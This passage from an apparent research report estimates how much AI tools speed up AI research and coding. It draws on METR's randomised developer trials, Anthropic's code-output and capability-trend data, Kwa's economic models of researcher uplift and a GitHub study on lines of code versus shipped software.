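Amdahl's law supports this reader. If people still have to do 5% of the coding work at their old speed and AI does everything else instantly, uplift is 20, the level that Kokotajlo associates with an automated coder. But if that last 5% was essential, the company couldn't dismiss its coders. To handle this, the full model assumes that AI eventually learns every coding task, and it estimates when from today's uplift and doubling time. If a few tasks turn out to be much harder for AI than the rest, coding uplift could reach 20 well before an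 automated coder exists.

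## Checking staff answers against trials, code output and capability trends

Forecasts that start from coding uplift inherit any mistakes lab staff make about their own productivity. Researchers can check staff answers against randomised trials, the amount of code a company produces, and how quickly its models improve. Each check uses something observable, such as hours or lines of code, but researchers need further assumptions to estimate the multiplier from it.

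### A trial in which AI slowed developers down

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial run for METR with 16 software developers. The developers had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. Each developer listed real tasks, such as fixing bugs, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI for each task. When they could, they mostly chose Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet in Cursor Pro, a code editor with AI features, but could use other tools or none.

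They worked on 246 tasks, which took two hours on average, and reported their time on each. Because they defined the tasks before the coin flip, AI couldn't improve the result just by making code longer or leading people to split one job into several. Those effects can distort the results of studies that count lines of code or pull requests.

Before starting, the developers expected AI to shorten their tasks by 24%. Afterwards, they believed it had shortened them by 20%, a speedup of 1.25. Tasks actually took 19% longer when developers could use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39% longer), a speedup of 0.84. The developers' estimate afterwards was therefore off by 39 percentage points. Outside experts were further off. Economists predicted that tasks would be 39% shorter, and machine learning experts predicted 38%.

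Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence that five contributed. They don't conclude that AI slows down programmers in general. These developers knew their code extremely well, the projects had strict quality standards, and only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before.

### Why the old gap can't correct new answers

It is tempting to subtract the 40-point error from what lab staff reported in 2026. But there are several ways to do this, and they agree only for the trial itself. Each rule in this table turns the developers' believed speedup of 1.25 into the measured 0.84:

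| Correction | Someone who reports 2x | Someone who reports 4x |
|---|---|---|
| Add 39 percentage points to the time taken | 1.1x | 1.6x |
| Divide the speedup by 1.49 | 1.3x | 2.7x |
| Subtract 0.41 from the speedup | 1.6x | 3.6x |

For instance, someone who reports a 2x speedup claims tasks take 50% as long as before. Adding 39 percentage points makes that 89%, or a speedup of 1.1x. The trial can't show which rule is right for larger speedups, because it didn't measure any.

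The size of the error may also have changed. People have had more practice with AI since early 2025, which could make them better at judging time savings. But they now run several agents at once and take on more Cadillac tasks, which makes the savings harder to judge. This is the only study METR knows of that compared survey answers with an experiment on the same people.

Surveys and trials may differ partly because they measure different things. The trial timed tasks that developers had already picked, which is close to measuring uplift on old tasks, while lab staff often seem to report uplift on new tasks. These two measures would usually differ even if staff judged their uplift perfectly.

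### When developers refuse to work without AI

In August 2025, METR started a larger trial with newer tools. Its 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, worked on more than 800 tasks. The ten returning developers took 18% less time with AI (a speedup of 1.22), although the confidence interval runs from 38% less to 9% more. The new recruits took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

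METR considers these results unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of the participants said they had held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

Omitting a single task can greatly change a trial's result. Suppose a developer submits seven tasks that each take two hours by hand and 1.7 hours with AI. The measured saving in total time would be 15%. Adding one task that takes 20 hours by hand and two hours with AI would raise it to 59%.

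Whether the trial should include that task depends on what the evaluator wants to measure. If the developer would never have spent 20 hours on it without AI, it wasn't one of their old tasks, and counting all 18 saved hours would overstate AI's value. But if they would have done it anyway, leaving it out understates that value. METR thinks its estimates are probably too low overall.

The trial had other problems too. METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to give up AI. One developer completed none of their tasks that were randomly assigned to be done without AI. Others worked on something else while an agent ran, so they found it hard to say how much time they had spent on the original task.

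METR is considering shorter experiments with higher pay. It could also assign each developer to work either always with AI or always without it. This would stop developers from holding back particular tasks, but it might drive away even more of the people who rely on AI. The pilot that compared Fable 5 with Opus 4.6 avoids the issue because every group uses AI.

To convert the result into a multiplier, suppose lab researchers gain as much on coding as the ten returning developers did, spend half their time coding and gain nothing on the rest. With an exponent of 0.5 for coding's share of their work and 0.55 for labour's share of progress, the multiplier is

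$$1.22^{0.5 \times 0.55} \approx 1.06.$$

The ends of the confidence interval give multipliers of 0.98 and 1.14. If AI sped up all their work by a factor of 1.22, the multiplier would be about 1.12. These estimates are below the range of 1.2 to 1.5 that staff answers imply for early 2026, but they are based on older models and are probably too low. The trial is therefore a reason to distrust high answers, but it doesn't rule out a multiplier in that range.

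### From eight times the code to 2.8 times the research

Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per person per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Coding is only part of research, so this doesn't make them eight times as productive. In July 2026, Kwa used a simple economic model to estimate how much more productive the extra code would make them.

The model treats research output as a combination of code and everything else a researcher produces. If researchers spent a share $\beta$ of their time coding before AI, code output has risen by a factor $M$ and other output hasn't changed, a Cobb-Douglas function gives

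$$U = M^{\beta} = 8^{0.5} \approx 2.83,$$

where $U$ is researcher uplift, or serial labour acceleration. Kwa uses a $\beta$ of 0.5 because it is roughly the median of what people he asks find reasonable. With 0.3 the uplift would be 1.9, and with 0.7 it would be 4.3.

A Cobb-Douglas function assumes that code can replace other work to a moderate extent. To test this assumption, Kwa uses a more general model with an elasticity of substitution $\sigma$ between the two. If AI makes an hour of coding $g$ times as productive, and researchers divide their time as well as possible, then

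$$U = \left(\beta g^{\sigma-1} + 1 - \beta\right)^{1/(\sigma-1)}, \qquad M = \frac{g^{\sigma}}{U^{\sigma-1}}.$$

Nobody outside Anthropic knows $g$ or $\sigma$, but $M$ is 8, so each value of $\sigma$ implies a value for $g$ and one for $U$:

| Elasticity $\sigma$ | Implied speedup per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114x | 3.5% | 2.56 |
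| 0.5 | 23x | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8x | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8x | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2x | 95% | 3.07 |

The uplift hardly depends on how well code substitutes for other work, because two effects nearly cancel. If code is a poor substitute, extra code is worth less. But researchers would then spend less time coding, so AI must have made them extremely fast at it to reach eight times the output, which frees a lot of time for other work. If code is a good substitute, extra code is worth more, but part of the increase comes from researchers spending more time coding.

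Near $\sigma = 1$, a small change in $\sigma$ changes the logarithm of $U$ by approximately

$$\beta(1-\beta)\left[\frac{(\ln M)^2}{2} - \ln M\right](\sigma - 1).$$

The bracket is zero when $\ln M = 2$, or $M = e^2 \approx 7.4$. Anthropic's 8 happens to be very close to this. METR's interactive version of the model, *Uplift is insensitive to σ, assuming ~8× code output*, shows that the uplift stays within 3% of 2.83 for any elasticity between 0.5 and 2.

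This result won't hold if code output keeps growing. If $M$ reached 64, the same formulas would give an uplift of 3.8 with an elasticity of 0.5 and 17 with an elasticity of 2, so forecasters would need to know the elasticity.

### Longer code, less useful code and time spent badly

The larger uncertainty is whether a line of code accomplishes as much as it used to. In METR's first trial, ten developers did tasks both with and without AI, and their finished pull requests added somewhere between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines with it. Kwa takes 1.83 as a rough central estimate. If Anthropic's new code is 1.83 times as long for the same functionality, real code output has risen only 8/1.83 ≈ 4.4-fold, and uplift is about 2.1.

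AI probably also speeds up work on simple, low-stakes code more than work on code that has to be right. Kwa models this by giving high-stakes code a third of the speedup on a logarithmic scale, so an 8-fold gain on simple code comes with a 2-fold gain on high-stakes code. This lowers his estimate from 2.83 to between 2.33 and 2.66. Adjusting for longer code as well lowers it to between 1.84 and 2.08.

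Kwa doubts that longer code inflates the total by much more than a factor of 2. Code per person was 2.5 times its old level in the last quarter of 2025, when AI already wrote most of the code. It rose to 5.8 times and then 8 times that old level in the next two quarters. In his experience, the newer models don't write much longer code than the ones before them, so most of the later increase should be real.

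Even concise code may do little for research. According to Anthropic, Claude made over 800 fixes in April 2026 that cut one class of errors in the company's service by a factor of 1,000. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do this. The fixes help customers and add to the code count, but they don't improve Anthropic's algorithms, and nobody would have spent four years on them.

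The model also assumes that researchers divide their time well. Suppose they enjoy coding with AI so much that they raise its share of their time from 50% to 75%, while each hour of coding becomes 5.3 times as productive. Code output is still 8 times as high, but they do only half as much other work. With a Cobb-Douglas function, their uplift is √(8 × 0.5) = 2, but the formula would still give 2.83. Recording how staff spend their time wouldn't fully solve this, because coding more might also be a sensible choice if code can replace other work.

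The eightfold increase is also an average. If half the staff produced 14 times as much code as before and the other half twice as much, the average increase would still be eightfold, but the average uplift would be about 2.6.

Kwa's own central estimate is about 2.5, from coding agents alone. His colleague Nate Rush finds an uplift of 2 plausible but thinks the argument puts too much weight on one metric. If code is 1.5 times as long as before and about half of it has very little value, Rush reckons, real code output has risen only about 2.5-fold. These views lead to different multipliers when converted with an exponent of 0.55:

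| Assumption | Real increase in code | Researcher uplift | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every line is worth as much as before | 8x | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| Code is 1.83 times as long | 4.4x | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| Rush's example | 2.5x | 1.6 | 1.3 |

Rush's example matches Greenblatt's guess of 1.55 for serial labour acceleration, and the first row is well below the 4x from Anthropic's survey. But all three rows assume AI helps only with code. If it also made other work 1.3 times as fast, the 2.8 would become 3.2. So the code count makes a 4x uplift look doubtful but doesn't rule it out.

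### How much of the extra code becomes software

Code output outside the labs shows how much smaller the gain in useful finished work can be than the gain in code written. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers share and manage code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from a year earlier and compared how their output changed over the following months.

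They distinguish autocomplete, which suggests code as a person types, from agents that work alongside the developer and agents that work independently. The table gives output after adoption as a multiple of output before:

| Output | Agents alongside the developer | All three kinds of tool |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 8.4x | 17.3x |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.1x | 2.8x |
| Pull requests | 1.7x | 2.5x |
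| Projects worked on | 1.3x | 1.5x |
| Releases of finished software | 1.2x | 1.3x |

The 8.4x increase in lines of code is close to Anthropic's 8x. Kwa's formula would convert it into an uplift of 2.9, yet these developers released only 20% more software. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to work people still have to do, such as reviewing code and preparing releases. Anthropic also reports that human code review has become a bottleneck.

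Still, 1.2 isn't a better estimate of uplift at Anthropic than 2.9. Release counts don't reflect how many improvements each release contains, and AI researchers can learn from an experiment without releasing anything. Anthropic also counts merged code, most of which has presumably passed some review, whereas the GitHub figure includes all changes.

The GitHub figures also average each developer's percentage change, so people who rarely code have a large effect on the result. Agents that work alongside the developer more than tripled commits for the least active quarter of developers but raised them by only 62% for the most active quarter, who are probably more like lab engineers. Some of the increase may come from people adopting new tools when they are about to do more work. Developers who adopted Docker, which is not an AI tool, made 23% more commits afterwards.

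Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the output of one stage and the human effort in the next, which is below the 0.5 that Kwa considers the minimum. In Kwa's model, an elasticity of 0.25 would require AI to make coding about 270 times as fast, with researchers spending less than 2% of their time on it. The uplift would still be about 2.5. The two elasticities describe different things, since Kwa's is between coding and the rest of research. But the GitHub results weaken his assumption that eight times as many lines mean eight times as much useful code.

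Demirer and colleagues also looked at four app marketplaces. Developers published more new apps, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't increase in any of the four. Similarly, a lab could start many more projects without finding more improvements to its algorithms.

### Whether a steeper trend means a higher multiplier

If AI speeds up research, models should eventually improve faster. Anthropic checks for this as part of deciding whether AI has doubled its overall pace of progress, the threshold in its safety policy. For its April 2026 system card on Mythos Preview, Anthropic built its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index from about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal. A statistical method puts the models' abilities and the benchmarks' difficulty on one scale, which lets Anthropic compare models tested on different benchmarks.

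Anthropic then drew one straight line through the scores of its best models before a chosen date and another through those after it. Dividing the second slope by the first gives the change in pace. Using three different dates, Anthropic found that its models were improving between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast as before. The range is wide because there are few models to fit and most benchmarks are too easy to measure Mythos Preview's ability precisely.

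The company still concluded that Mythos Preview did not cross the threshold, mainly because in everyday use the model didn't seem close to replacing its researchers and engineers. It also gave four reasons why the steeper trend didn't mean that AI had doubled the company's pace of progress. One was that the advances it could identify came from human researchers, who said in interviews that the AI available at the time had given them no significant help. Anthropic says this is its most direct evidence but also the hardest to back up in public, because the details would reveal sensitive research. Outside reviewers have seen some non-public evidence, including results from Anthropic's internal monitoring, which METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists among the material it used to review the company's February 2026 risk report.

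A company can improve faster without any help from AI, so AI's contribution has to be separated from other causes. Suppose a company gets no help from AI, which makes its multiplier 1, and training compute and algorithms each supply half of its progress. If its training compute starts to grow twice as fast, overall progress becomes 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 = 1.5 times as fast. If the company also doubles its research staff, the square-root rule and an exponent of 0.55 make algorithmic progress about 1.2 times as fast, and overall progress becomes 1.6 times as fast as it was originally.

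The opposite mistake is to conclude from an unchanged trend that AI isn't speeding up research. If ideas had become harder to find, so that people alone would make algorithmic progress at 80% of the old pace, a multiplier of 1.25 would leave the trend unchanged.

A single model above the trend is also weak evidence of a lasting change. Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.7 puts the earlier trend at about 13.6 points a year and Mythos Preview about 5.8 points above it. A doubled pace would produce that gap in about five months, but one unusually successful training run could also produce it. Opus 4.7 was only about 1 point above the trend, but that doesn't show that the acceleration had stopped, because Opus 4.7 was less capable than Mythos Preview and so wasn't part of the frontier that the test follows.

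The same is true of Opus 4.8, which did not advance the frontier according to its *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026). In July 2026, Anthropic judged that Opus 5 was about as capable at AI research as Mythos 5 and did not cross the threshold. In September, Anthropic described the effect of Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on its research as in line with current trends, and METR's testing supported this. The multiplier could still be high if the current trend already includes a lot of help from AI. In a later assessment of the company, METR guessed that AI caused around 80% of the acceleration since October 2025, a period that includes months when staff were already using Mythos Preview.

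Even a correct test of AI's contribution could miss a large acceleration, because it leaves out growth in compute. Kwa calculates that a researcher uplift of 3.5 would double the pace of research with compute held fixed. If the company's compute also grew eightfold over two years, research would go about 5.1 times as fast by the time AI's contribution alone had doubled the pace. The multiplier should exclude the effect of compute, but people who want to know how soon dangerous systems might arrive need the total acceleration.

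### Help from earlier models and feedback loops

Anthropic also argued that even if AI had caused the steeper trend, Mythos Preview wouldn't be responsible, because any AI that helped build it must have been an earlier model.

In a footnote to his Redwood Research post, Greenblatt calls this argument backward. If weaker models had already sped up research a great deal, a stronger one should speed it up even more. For instance, a multiplier of 1.5 from earlier models would be a reason to expect more than 1.5 from Mythos Preview. He considers this a minor or moderate problem with the assessment. The problem doesn't affect Anthropic's separate claim that human researchers made the key advances.

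Anthropic's own measures of automation support Greenblatt's assumption that newer models help more. In one test, Anthropic asks each model to make a small training program run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 achieved an average speedup of about 3x in May 2025, and Mythos Preview achieved about 52x in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4x. In real coding sessions, Claude's success rate on the most open-ended tasks rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76%, although another copy of Claude judged the results.

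Anthropic also asked models to suggest a better next step at 129 moments when its researchers had gone off course. Another Claude model, which could see how each session had turned out, preferred the suggestions from Opus 4.5 in 51% of cases and those from Mythos Preview in 64%. At 127 moments where the researchers had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

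None of these results measures the pace of progress. Anthropic warns that the 52x figure depends on how inefficient the starting code is, so it isn't a speedup of real training.

They can still be compared with the rough threshold from Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, who calculate that progress could keep accelerating by itself if research productivity rose by at least 15% per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic's code output grew eightfold over the roughly 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8, or about 14% per point. Research productivity has almost certainly grown more slowly than that. Kwa's uplift of 2.83 is equivalent to about 7% per point, and the multiplier of 1.8 that it implies is equivalent to less than 4%. But code output more than tripled between the end of 2025 and the middle of 2026, so the latest gains per point may be well above these averages.
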